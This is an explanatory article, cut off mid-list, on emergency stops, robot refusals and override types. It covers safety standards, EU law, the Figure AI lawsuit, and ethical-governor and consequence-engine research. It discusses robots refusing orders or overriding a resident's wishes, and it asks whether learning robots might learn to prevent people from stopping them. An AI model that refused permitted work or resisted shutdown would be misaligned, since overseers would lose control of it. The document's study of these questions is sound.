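# Emergency stops and ethical-conflict overrides in robots

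## What stops, refusals, overrides and calls for help are

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that lets a person halt a machine immediately, whatever it is doing. Factory robots routinely have one, and engineering standards govern how it must work. Robots are now also used in hospitals, homes, city streets and armies, where they can act wrongly without malfunctioning, by carrying out an order they should not or by following one rule at the expense of another. Some researchers therefore want robots to halt, refuse or ask for help on their own when they detect an ethical conflict. Others would rather keep the stop under human control, or doubt that software should make such judgements. The dispute covers factory arms, care and household robots, humanoids, driverless cars and armed robots.

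The word "override" causes a lot of confusion because people use it for different events. A worker who hits the stop button overrides the robot. So does a passenger who forces a driverless taxi to make an illegal U-turn after the taxi has refused, an example from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026). A sentence such as "people must always be able to override the robot" can therefore mean that people must be able to stop an action or that they must be able to force one, which are nearly opposite requirements. People also speak of an ethical override when the robot's own software blocks an order. In all, the word refers to, or is closely associated with, five separate events.

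| Event | Who begins it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Override to stop | A person | The person halts an act that the robot would otherwise carry out. |
| Self-halt | The robot | The robot stops because its software judges that going on may be wrong. |
| Refusal | The robot | The robot declines an order, with or without giving a reason. |
| Escalation | The robot | The robot hands the decision to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. |
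| Override to proceed | A person | The person makes the robot carry out an act that it has refused or blocked. |

These events can follow one another. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a scheme in which the robot examines an order and may refuse it with reasons. The person may then try to override the refusal, and that attempt starts another round of examination.

### A resident on the floor

Suppose a care robot finds an elderly resident on the bedroom floor. She is awake, says the fall was nothing, and tells the robot not to call anyone.

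*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes draft rules for a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. One rule requires the robot to call emergency support within four minutes of finding a person on the floor. If the person does not assent, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

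If the robot starts to place the call anyway and the resident presses its stop button, she has used an override to stop. The button works the same way whether she has a bruise or a broken hip. Depending on how the makers wired it, the button may cut off the motors but not the telephone link, in which case pressing it won't prevent the call.

In a self-halt, the robot stops where it is because its software detects a conflict between the resident's order and the duty to get help. The robot has not accepted her order, but no call goes out, so to her the halt looks exactly like obedience. Halting in this case therefore favors her order over the duty to get help by default.

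In a refusal, the robot declines a person's order. That usually means doing nothing, but here the order was not to ring for help, so a robot that refuses it rings. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), people rate three responses to a supervisor who asks a robot to lift a crate above its rated capacity. The robot lifts it, refuses and voices worry that someone may get hurt, or refuses and offers to bring a dolly. The paper calls the last of these a constructive refusal. In the bedroom-floor case, the robot might offer to ring the resident's daughter instead of an ambulance.

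Escalation would refer the decision to someone else, perhaps the night nurse. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) includes such a step in a rule about medicine. The robot accepts a user's refusals of a non-critical drug until they reach a set number, then reports them to a human supervisor. Escalation is more awkward in the case of the fallen resident, because she forbade the robot to tell the nurse. The philosopher Tom Sorell partly supports her position in *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear* (Robohub, 2017). He argues that an older person can rationally prefer the after-effects of a fall to a life under heavy monitoring, and that where a competent adult risks only minor injury, respecting their choice includes not informing others. On that view, the robot would wrong her by contacting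 the nurse, whatever the nurse then decided.

An override to proceed can happen only after the robot has refused an order. Suppose the resident orders the robot to lift her to her feet, and it refuses because lifting her could worsen a fracture. If she insists and makes it lift her anyway, she has overridden its refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would allow this because the refusal protects only the person who gave the order. They would not let a user override a refusal that protects other people, who have not consented to the risk. They also want the person who insists to show that they have the authority to do so and to accept liability for the result.

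### What counts as an ethical conflict

A robot faces an ethical conflict when it cannot satisfy all the orders, norms and people's claims that apply to it. A norm here is any standard of right conduct from morality, law or custom. Townsend and colleagues similarly define a "normative conflict" as one in which two actions ought to happen but cannot both happen.

Such a conflict may have an easy answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* opens with an example from Plato in which a man has borrowed a weapon and its owner, no longer in his right mind, asks for it back. The duty to protect people from harm outweighs the duty to return what one has borrowed, and few people would disagree. Philosophers call a conflict a "genuine dilemma" only when neither duty outweighs the other. Robots will face the easier kind far more often, but they still have to detect it, because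 a robot with only a rule to return borrowed things would hand over the weapon.

In the simplest kind of conflict, an order goes against a norm. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an assistant to write and send phishing emails. No moral reason supports that order, so nothing of value is lost if the assistant refuses. The resident's "don't call anyone" also goes against a norm, but a second norm, respect for a competent adult's choices, supports it, so a robot that refuses her sacrifices something that matters morally.

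Two rules can also conflict when nobody has given an order. Besides its rule about falls, the prototype has a rule that requires it to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the robot finds the resident, the call is due at three minutes, but the falls rule forbids calling until four. Calinescu and colleagues found this conflict with automated checking software and cut the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the two-minute deadline. If the resident is still on the floor and still objecting after that minute, the new rule as written neither requires nor forbids a call.

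Whether two rules conflict depends on how strict the test is. The philosopher Ruth Marcus, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them in every circumstance. By that test the two emergency rules are consistent, because there could be a world in which smoke alarms never go off near people who have fallen. Calinescu and colleagues use a stricter test, under which two rules conflict if no robot, whatever its design, could always obey both. Their test is more useful for a robot that has to work in a real flat, where a smoke alarm can go off near someone who has fallen.

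A robot can also face conflicting claims from two people. A nurse robot that one patient has asked for water may see another patient going into cardiac arrest. The greater urgency of the cardiac arrest settles that case, but two claims can be equally urgent. If two residents have fallen in different rooms, the same norm, to help a person who has fallen, applies to both, so ranking norms cannot break the tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the parallel case of two people drowning when a rescuer can reach only one. One reply is that the rescuer must save one of them and does no wrong by choosing either. People find that reply natural enough, but a robot still needs a way to choose.

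People's claims can also conflict when they give a robot orders. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, points out that a robot may have to rank the instructions of two people who contradict each other, perhaps unknowingly. For example, the resident's daughter might telephone the robot and order it to make the call that her mother has forbidden. There are more ways for such conflicts to arise in a care home. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), which considers a service robot in such a home, lists medication, wallets and residents' medical records among the items that could raise an ethical problem if the robot fetched them. It extends the concern to staff and visitors, since the person who asks for a wallet may not be its owner.

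Several situations resemble an ethical conflict but call for a different response. One is a physical hazard, which the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), a European Union law on machinery, defines as "a potential source of injury or damage to health". When a worker steps too close to a moving arm and the machine's safety sensors halt it, engineers call this a protective stop. The sensors measure distance or contact, and setting them requires no theory of right and wrong. A slightly harder case is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light while a driver runs the red, because the robot has to disobey an order. But the owner would presumably withdraw the order on learning of the car, so owner and robot do not disagree about what matters. There is also no ethical conflict when a household robot declines to bring a sandwich because its battery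 is empty.

Doubt about the facts is easy to mistake for an ethical conflict. The first version of the prototype's rule allowed the robot to call for help only if the person on the floor assented. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule would have prevented calls for the people who needed help most. Calinescu and colleagues changed the rule to require assent only when the person is responsive, which meant giving the robot the ability to ask whether the person is okay and check for a response. A better sensor or another question can resolve this kind of doubt, but not the conflict that remains when a resident in her right mind clearly says she wants no one to come.

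A robot can also be unsure which norm should prevail, even when it knows all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an epistemic conflict, in which one duty may well outweigh the other but the agent cannot tell which. A robot in this position faces a real conflict, whereas one that halts or calls for a person when there is no conflict has raised a false alarm.

### The robot that ran in circles

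Isaac Asimov's science-fiction story *Runaround* (1942) is an early portrayal of a robot that faces a conflict and handles it in none of these five ways. *Runaround* set out what became known as the Three Laws of Robotics. First, a robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act. Second, it must obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First Law. Third, it must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with either of the other two laws.

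In the story, two engineers on Mercury need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun, and one of them sends a robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later it has not come back, and tracking shows that it has circled the pool four times in two hours. The area near the selenium is dangerous to the robot, and two details have brought the Second Law, obedience, into balance with the Third, self-preservation. The engineer gave the order casually, with no hint that lives depended on it, so the Second Law has a weaker effect. Speedy's model is very expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third. The danger makes the robot retreat when it gets close to the pool, and the order makes it return when it is farther away. According to EBSCO's reference entry on the story collection, self-preservation "exactly balances, at that distance"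 the law of obedience.

Speedy neither halts nor refuses the order. It also does not report that it is in difficulty, although Clarke notes that the laws would generally leave a robot free to seek clarification. The men's attempt to override it and make it stop fails too. When they find the robot and call it over, it answers with nonsense and scraps of Gilbert and Sullivan and runs off. They regain control only when one of them risks his life by walking out into the lethal heat. The First Law outranks the other two, so Speedy comes to rescue him.

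A strict ranking of the laws would have prevented Speedy's deadlock. As written, the Second Law outranks the Third however casually someone gives the order, but in Speedy's brain the laws act as forces of varying strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, objects to strict rankings because moral rules do not keep a fixed order. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, for example, but the harm may be slight and the promise very important. A robot that always placed the First Law above the Second would override the wishes of the resident on the floor to spare her a bruise. Sorell makes much the same complaint about the laws.

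### Where the views divide

There are four competing views on how to build robots for such cases. The first is that people should control the stop, which should be simple enough to work however the robot's software classifies the situation. The second is that the robot should check its own actions and refuse wrongful orders. It could do this with an ethical governor, a software component that tests each proposed action against ethical rules before the motors carry it out. The third, escalation, is that the robot should pause and ask a person. The fourth is that moral judgement should be left entirely to the people who design, own and operate robots.

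The disagreement is about four questions. Can a robot recognise an ethical conflict and distinguish it from a hazard or a gap in its information? Is a robot safe once it has stopped if the resident is still lying beside it? Who should make the final decision when a person and the robot disagree, and do people use that power well? Will a robot that learns from experience learn to keep people from stopping it?

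## The view that people should hold the stop and that it should be simple

The view that people should hold the stop comes from safety engineers, who were fitting red stop buttons to machines long before anyone built a care robot. The International Organization for Standardization sets out the rules for these buttons in *Safety of machinery* (2015), known as ISO 13850. The standard requires that a single human action start the emergency stop, and that the stop override every other function in every operating mode. Designers must also make sure that a person can decide whether to press the button without having to consider the effects.

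Suppose a worker sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a robot's gripper. If pressing the stop button might drop a heavy load on the colleague, the worker would have to weigh the two dangers while the arm kept pulling. ISO 13850 instead requires designers to work out in advance how the machine can stop without creating additional hazards.

Once the designers have done that work, the button works the same way whether the robot has a broken sensor, is obeying a malicious order, or has ethical software that has produced a bad decision. An ethical governor, by contrast, blocks only the acts that its rules classify as wrong, so an act that its programmers did not foresee can get past it. A cleaner or a visitor can press the button without understanding the robot, knowing what it is doing, or having any authority over it.

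The stop also bypasses the software it has to halt. If the program that plans a robot's movements crashes or makes a bad choice, a stop command that ran through the same program might fail when someone needed it. Someone who holds this view can still accept a robot that refuses some orders, as long as the refusal software cannot block the stop button.

### From the button to the motor

The usual emergency stop is a mushroom-shaped red button that locks in place when pressed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets the rules for its construction in *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), which also covers the trip wires that run along conveyor belts. The standard includes tests of the latch and requirements for direct opening action.

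In an emergency stop button with direct opening action, current flows through a pair of closed contacts while the machine runs. Pressing the button forces the contacts apart through a rigid link. A spring might be too weak to separate contacts that had welded together, but a rigid link has to move the contact with it. Because the loss of current is the signal to stop, a cut wire or a loose plug also halts the machine. Designers accept some needless stops so that a damaged cable cannot silently disable the button.

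The current runs to a safety relay or safety controller, which is separate from the computer that plans the robot's movements. The circuit usually has two parallel channels, so one stuck contact cannot keep the machine running. When the current stops, the relay cuts power to the motors or prevents the motor drives from producing torque. On many robot arms, springs then clamp the brakes, which need electricity to stay open.

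Some of this equipment contains software. ABB, which makes robots and industrial controls, supplies a ready-made program block that monitors an emergency stop button. Such software is simple in that it has one narrow job, so engineers can test it far more thoroughly than a program that interprets camera images and plans a robot's actions.

Some makers of humanoid robots want closer links between the two kinds of software. A mid-2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint describes a system from the chip designer Nvidia that interprets sensor data about hazards and decides whether the robot should stop or keep working. Nvidia's Amit Goel said that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. The system concerns automatic stops more than the red button, and it may well prevent unnecessary stops. But each added connection could also let a fault in the complicated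 software reach the software that has to stop the robot.

After someone presses the button, the stop stays in force until a person deliberately releases it. The previous edition of the emergency stop standard (ISO, 2006) required mechanical latching and manual reset. Releasing the button must not restart the machine; it only allows a separate start command. Otherwise a worker who twisted the button free could start the machine while a colleague was still reaching into it.

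### Three ways to stop

Cutting the power at once is only one way of stopping a machine. IEC 60204-1, the standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories, which the motor maker JVL quotes in one of its manuals:

- **Category 0** removes power from the motors immediately. Engineers call this an uncontrolled stop.
- **Category 1** uses the motors' power to bring the machine to a controlled stop, then removes it.
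- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* illustrates the difference with a cold mill, which rolls sheet metal under high tension. A category 1 stop lowers the tension gradually, whereas a sudden loss of power would leave the sheet under tension and might break it. The article recommends category 0 in a fire, because people need to get out immediately.

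ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to use category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, but not category 2. The sensor maker wenglor also rules out category 2 in the event of danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a further fault could set the motors moving again. Robots do use category 2 for less urgent pauses. The robot maker Universal Robots explains that a safety-related control system then checks that the robot stays where it stopped. ABB's help page for its program block mentions category 2 as an option for an emergency stop, which contradicts ISO 13850.

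A category 1 stop is gentler, but for a moment the machine still depends on its drives to brake correctly. A category 0 stop depends on less equipment, but gravity and momentum then determine how the machine moves, and a two-legged robot may fall over.

### How often the stop may fail

Any circuit can fail, so engineers limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously, which means failing in a way that leaves it unable to protect anyone. ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, has five performance levels, from a to e. The last column of the table converts each rate into years of continuous running per failure.

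| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Its 2011 edition required level d by default, with a Category 3 architecture. According to Universal Robots, a single fault in such an architecture cannot lead to loss of the safety function. These architecture categories are unrelated to the stop categories. The 2025 edition specifies requirements function by function and sets lower requirements for small, slow robots that can exert little force. Level d remains the usual benchmark for full-size arms.

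Level d is a strict standard for one robot, but failures add up across a large fleet. Global Times (2026) reports that China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots this year. If 100,000 robots each ran for 2,000 hours a year with stops that only just met level d, about 200 of those stops would fail dangerously every year. Most failures would hurt nobody, because a failed stop matters only if someone needs it before anyone finds the fault. Regular testing therefore matters, and households are much less likely than factories to do it.

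These figures give the chance that the circuit will fail when someone presses the button. They don't include the chance that nobody presses it.

### Why engineers treat the button as a backup

An earlier edition of the emergency stop standard, ISO (1996), called the stop a "backup measure", and ISO 13850 now calls it a "complementary protective measure" that must not replace other safeguards.

The reasoning is in ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety, which Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) adopts without technical change. The standard requires designers to reduce risk in a fixed order. They start with the machine itself, for example by limiting its speed, weight or force. If that isn't enough, they add guards, sensors and complementary measures such as the emergency stop. Finally, they provide warnings and instructions for the risks that remain. Safe design comes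 first because only it can eliminate a hazard, and because experience has shown that even good safeguards can fail or people can get around them.

Cobot, a company that makes wheeled robots for hospitals and factories, follows the first step. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that the robots move at walking pace and do not have a crushing grip. This design limits the injury if a robot bumps into a patient, even when nobody reaches a stop button.

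Leuze, another sensor maker, ranks the emergency stop below technical safeguards and design changes because it depends on a person. A protective stop can react before anyone has noticed the danger. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system at the company to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop, so that neither has to substitute for the other.

ISO 12100 accepts that some machines should not have an emergency stop. If a machine cannot stop quickly without creating new hazards, or if stopping would not reduce the risk, designers should ask whether an emergency stop is the best solution. The simple view therefore does not require every robot to have an off switch.

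### The lawsuit against Figure AI

A lawsuit against Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, concerns how much of this tradition a new industry will keep. Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, filed it in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

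According to a summary by the law firm DDG, the complaint alleges that Gruendel advised senior managers in writing to maintain a certified emergency stop system. It also alleges that the company stopped its safety certification efforts and dismissed him on 2 September 2025, days after his most detailed warnings, citing a "change in direction". Mike Kalil's blog summary, *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, adds the allegation that employees stood close to the robots without reliable emergency stop controls. Gruendel also claims that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that a malfunctioning one cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

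Figure AI denies the allegations. Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that the company attributes Gruendel's dismissal to poor performance and calls the claims falsehoods that it will discredit in court. Gruendel has asked for a jury trial. The published accounts date from the opening of the case, before any court had tested the evidence, so they don't establish what Figure AI did.

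Certification matters because people cannot judge an emergency stop by looking at it. A red button wired through the robot's main computer can look the same as one with its own safety circuit. Someone standing beside the robot has to trust that a competent person has checked the wiring.

### Stops without wires and robots at home

A factory arm stays in one place, so its designers can put a wired button within reach of the people around it. A mobile robot may be at the far end of a corridor when someone needs to stop it. A wireless stop works from a distance, but the radio link can fail or the handset's battery can run out.

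Engineers usually deal with this by having the handset continually transmit permission to run, so that the robot stops when the transmissions cease. Losing the link then stops the robot, as with the cut wire, but radio links drop out far more often than cables break. A hospital robot that stops in every lift and stairwell will soon annoy its users, who may look for ways around the safety system.

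People can also mistake a disconnected handset for a working one. In 1996, ISO warned designers to avoid confusion between active and inactive devices where people can disconnect a portable stop control. Someone who grabs a disconnected stop button in an emergency loses time and may believe that the robot is about to stop. The 2026 IEC standard now includes requirements for buttons whose lighting changes their colour to show whether they are active. If several robots share a building, people also need to know which robots each button stops. ISO 13850 calls the machinery that a button stops the button's "span of control" and requires designers to make each span identifiable where a machine has more than one.

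ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, gives safety functions that someone starts at the machine, such as an emergency stop, precedence over every remote command. A nurse standing beside a robot could therefore stop it regardless of a remote operator's commands. The draft also adds the "self-evolving behaviour" of artificial intelligence to what designers must consider when they look for hazards. It is not yet in force. According to the compliance firm IBF Solutions, the second draft failed a vote in October 2025 and a third went out for comment in summer 2026.

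IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers fail-safe design for machines that work with little or no human control. Fail-safe design keeps a system from doing harm when part of it fails. The standard sets out methods for developing, measuring and testing fail-safe mechanisms, and so extends the engineer's approach to cases where nobody is standing by to press a stop button. In those cases, though, the machine has to detect the failure itself, and the emergency stop was attractive because it did not require this.

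A robot's surroundings are also harder to control in a home than in a factory, where an employer can train staff, mark out a danger zone and arrange inspections. The people around a household robot may include a toddler, a guest who has never seen it before and a resident with dementia. ISO 12100 requires designers to consider what can happen when people use a professional machine in a non-professional setting. It also requires them to write instructions that untrained users can readily understand, though a guest is unlikely to have read them.

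A stop button that anyone can press can also cause problems in a home. A child might stop a robot that is bringing a grandparent's medicine, or an abusive relative might stop one that is calling for help. Makers could require a password or have the robot recognise authorised users, but then a stranger could not stop it in an emergency. Letting anyone stop the robot is reasonable where a needless halt does little harm. Where people depend on the robot, makers need to provide a way to notice that it has stopped and another way to get the task done.

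### What the law requires

The European Union's 2006 machinery directive requires emergency stops on most machinery. The exceptions are machines on which a stop would not reduce the risk and portable machines that people hold or guide by hand. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 replaces the directive on 20 January 2027 and keeps both the requirement and the exceptions. It also adds rules for autonomous mobile machines, including a requirement for a supervisory function that lets a person stop the machine from a distance or move it to a safe position.

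Article 14 of the EU's AI Act separately requires makers of high-risk AI systems, a legal class that includes some robots, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems and August 2027 for those in products such as machinery. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

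Article 14 requires more of people than ISO 13850 does. The people overseeing a system should understand what it can and cannot do, and should guard against relying on it too readily. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. A refusal is a kind of output, so that wording could cover an override to proceed as well as an override to stop. The engineering standards do not support making an override to proceed as simple as the stop button. Anyone may stop a machine because its designers have made stopping as safe as they can, but nobody has done the same for every act that a robot might refuse.

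In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. An annex recommended that designers include obvious opt-out mechanisms, or "kill switches", consistent with reasonable design objectives. Some news reports presented this as a call for mandatory switches, but the resolution did not bind robot makers. Their binding duties come from machinery law and the AI Act.

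China is considering a rule that would let users turn off a humanoid robot's emotional mode with one touch, Global Times reports, citing the state news agency Xinhua. The rule would be part of a mandatory ethics standard that officials have yet to write. In early December 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology said that it would seek public comment on a proposal to develop the standard. Under the plans, robots would also have to identify themselves as robots whenever they were switched on, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance.

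The proposal follows binding rules on software that imitates human companionship. These rules, in force since 15 July 2026, place specific limits on AI services that offer sustained emotional interaction, as the lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*. The humanoid proposal would address similar concerns about robots and would also bar them from encouraging users' emotional dependence.

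Like an emergency stop, the one-touch switch is meant to be simple, but it would change how the robot behaves towards its user and leave the motors running. Its effect is harder to define than cutting the current to a motor, because someone has to decide which words, gestures and tones of voice belong to an emotional mode. A user could press the switch and still find the robot's manner affectionate. The switch would also depend on the software it restrains, unless makers found a way to separate the two.

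### Seeing the wrong and reaching the button

Supporters of a simple, human-controlled emergency stop accept that it does nothing until a person notices a problem and reaches the control, which takes time. If a robot arm moves at one metre per second and a worker needs two seconds to recognise the danger and press the button, the arm travels two metres before it begins to stop. Some people also hesitate to press the button.

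Ethical wrongs are harder to notice than physical dangers. A bystander can see a robot arm swinging towards someone's head, but cannot tell whether a robot carrying a wallet across a care home is returning it to its owner or helping someone steal it. The harm may also be over before anyone could object, as when a robot shows a resident's medical record to the wrong visitor.

The button is also designed to stop movement, and a robot can do wrong without moving. If the care robot leaves the resident on the floor and does nothing, stopping it will not bring help. Stopping it also may not prevent the telephone call she has forbidden. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop must not impair other protective functions, such as the release of trapped people. ISO 12100 lists a way for trapped operators to call for help among the measures designers may need to provide. By analogy, the makers of a care robot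 have good reason to keep its telephone working after a stop, even if the resident pressed the button to prevent a call.

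## The view that the robot should check its own acts and refuse wrongful orders

Often no supervisor is near enough to press a stop button, for example when a care robot is alone with a resident at night. Because the robot is always present when it acts, supporters of the second view want it to test each act against ethical rules before carrying it out, and to refuse an order that fails the test.

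A robot can also check an act much faster than a supervisor can. A small research robot built in 2014 could run four rounds of checks, each comparing about 30 possible acts, in the two seconds a worker might need to press a button.

Sometimes only the robot can detect the harm. A guide robot can detect a car that its blind owner cannot see. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) gives the example of medical software that alerts a physician to what looks like a wrong dose. Without the machine, neither the owner nor the physician would know that anything was wrong, so neither would press a stop button.

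Designers who rely only on built-in precautions can cover only the cases they considered, and, as *Moral competency in autonomous agents* points out, nobody can imagine every way people will use a robot. Ethical rules have the same problem, since designers must also write them in advance. Supporters therefore need rules general enough to cover situations that nobody listed, and a robot that can apply them on the spot.

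### An ethical governor for an armed drone

The best-known design is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in 2009. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor checks only lethal acts, and the robot cannot carry one out unless the governor permits it.

Arkin's team tried out a prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it has authority to attack. The governor works as follows:

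1. The drone's control software proposes an attack. For the test, the designers had set that software to attack every enemy target it identified.
2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, for example that the target is inside the zone and that it is near a cultural landmark.
3. It checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the mission's rules of engagement. One of them forbids attacks near cultural landmarks, and a cemetery counts as a landmark.
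4. If no prohibition applied, the governor would look for an obligation, meaning a rule that requires force in this situation.
5. Because a prohibition does apply, the governor suppresses the attack and the drone carries on with its mission. The governor also reports which rule blocked the attack, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

The test for lethal force is therefore:

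force allowed ⇔ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (at least one obligation applies)

In everyday morality, many acts are optional, neither forbidden nor required. The governor removes that option for lethal force, which must be both permitted and obligatory. If the rules don't cover a target, the drone does not fire.

An attack that passes both checks still has to be proportionate. The governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least damage to bystanders and buildings. In the team's other scenario, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but may kill the people in the taxi, and it allows the attack. The amount of harm it allows depends on the target's military importance, rated from 1 to 5. At 5, the prototype's table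 permits even high collateral damage. The values were hypothetical, but in a real system someone would have to set them, and much of the moral judgement would lie in that choice.

These checks depend on the robot's evidence about its targets. Arkin's team states as a major assumption that robots will be able to tell targets apart accurately despite the fog of war, and to attach a reliable measure of uncertainty to each identification. The design bars force when certainty falls below a threshold, which helps only if the certainty figures are right. If the vision software labelled a farmer with a shovel as a soldier with 95 percent certainty, the governor could apply every rule correctly and still let the drone kill him. The simulated scenarios do not test the assumption, because the drone identified its targets correctly in them.

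### Predicting what each act will do

Blocking an attack is a sensible default for an armed drone, but a governor that can only block acts is much less useful in a care robot, because it cannot help a person whom the robot would harm by doing nothing.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, approached the problem by asking why people step in when a stranger is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. They do so partly because they mean well, but they also have to predict that the stranger will fall. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a robot a "consequence engine", a simulator that predicts how each possible next act would affect the robot and others. A separate layer of rules then compares the predictions and steers the robot's choice.

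In their worked example, a robot and a person are both heading towards a hole. The engine scores the danger of each outcome from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's act | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The robot avoids the hole and the person falls in. |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in. |
| Go ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person at low speed. |
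| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The robot is safe and the person falls in. |

If every act leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks an act that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the act that is least dangerous for the person, even at some risk to itself. In this case it moves forward and to the right, causing a minor collision to prevent a fall. A self-halt would mean standing still, which scores as badly for the person as driving away.

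The number of acts the engine can compare depends on computing speed. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so half a second of computing produced 300 seconds of simulation. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds, so the engine could compare about 30 acts every half second.

On the physical robot, a formula replaced the scores from 0 to 10. It pulled the robot towards its destination and, when the simulation predicted danger to someone else, more strongly towards them. The robot was a small wheeled machine, and similar machines stood in for people. These proxies drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. An external motion-tracking system supplied all the machines' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop rather than on the robot.

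Winfield and colleagues ran three sets of trials. With no proxies present, the robot steered around the hole every time. When one proxy headed for the hole, the robot successfully diverted it in every run by driving into its path and triggering the proxy's collision avoidance.

In the last set of runs, two proxies started at equal distances from the hole. Winfield (2014) reports 33 runs in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post that shares the paper's title. The robot saved one proxy in 16 runs and both in 3. In the other 14 (42 percent), it saved neither, although it had time to save one. These counts match the paper, which reports that the robot saved at least one proxy in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

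### Why the robot saved neither

In the videos, the robot started towards one proxy, turned towards the other and ran out of time. The engine chose afresh every half second and kept no record of its previous choice. Because the two dangers were almost equal, a tiny change in position could reverse its choice. Most of the successes were also due to chance. The proxies never started from exactly the same place or at exactly the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first and the robot reached that proxy before the choice reversed.

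The obvious fix is to make the robot remember its first choice and stick to it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) call this "just as bad" in their workshop slides, *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*. That seems too harsh for the experiment itself, because sticking to the first choice would probably have saved one proxy in most of the 14 failed runs. But a robot that never reconsidered would keep chasing someone who had already turned away from the hole. It would also have lost the second proxy in the three runs where the actual robot saved both by changing targets after the first rescue. A better rule might be to keep the first choice until that person is safe or the other person's danger becomes much greater.

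Making a robot stick to its choice does not determine whom it should choose. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for breaking ties but left it out because they thought ethicists should help decide it. A reader of the blog post pointed to a possible rule in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, where a robot that faces an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

Leaving the rule out still settles the question, as a later version of the engine shows. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a simulated world of 25 squares, small enough for software to check every possible sequence of events. They proved that if the robot detected a person in danger and had a clear path to them, that person never fell into the hole. They could not prove that nobody would fall, because the hole sometimes lay between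 the robot and the person.

This engine ranked people above robots but treated the two people as equals. When several acts were equally ethical, the robot took the one that brought it closest to its destination. It therefore always moved first to the same corner, and the person on that side never fell, while the other sometimes did. This difference came from a navigation setting, not from anyone's decision that one person mattered more, and the designers found it only because they had checked every case.

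The proof covers the engine's decisions in its model world and cannot show that the model matches a real street. Governors and consequence engines are also limited because they judge only single acts or short plans, according to *Mechanical Conscience* (2026). A care robot might reasonably accept a resident's refusal of one meal, and of the next, but accepting every refusal for a fortnight would be a serious mistake. The paper proposes keeping a running total of the robot's departures from acceptable behaviour, which it calls "mechanical guilt".

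### Five tests for accepting an order

The governor and the consequence engine check acts, whoever or whatever prompted them. When a person gives an order, the robot also has to take account of who is asking and has to reply. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, propose five questions that a robot should settle before it accepts:

1. Does it know how to do the task?
2. Is it physically able to do it?
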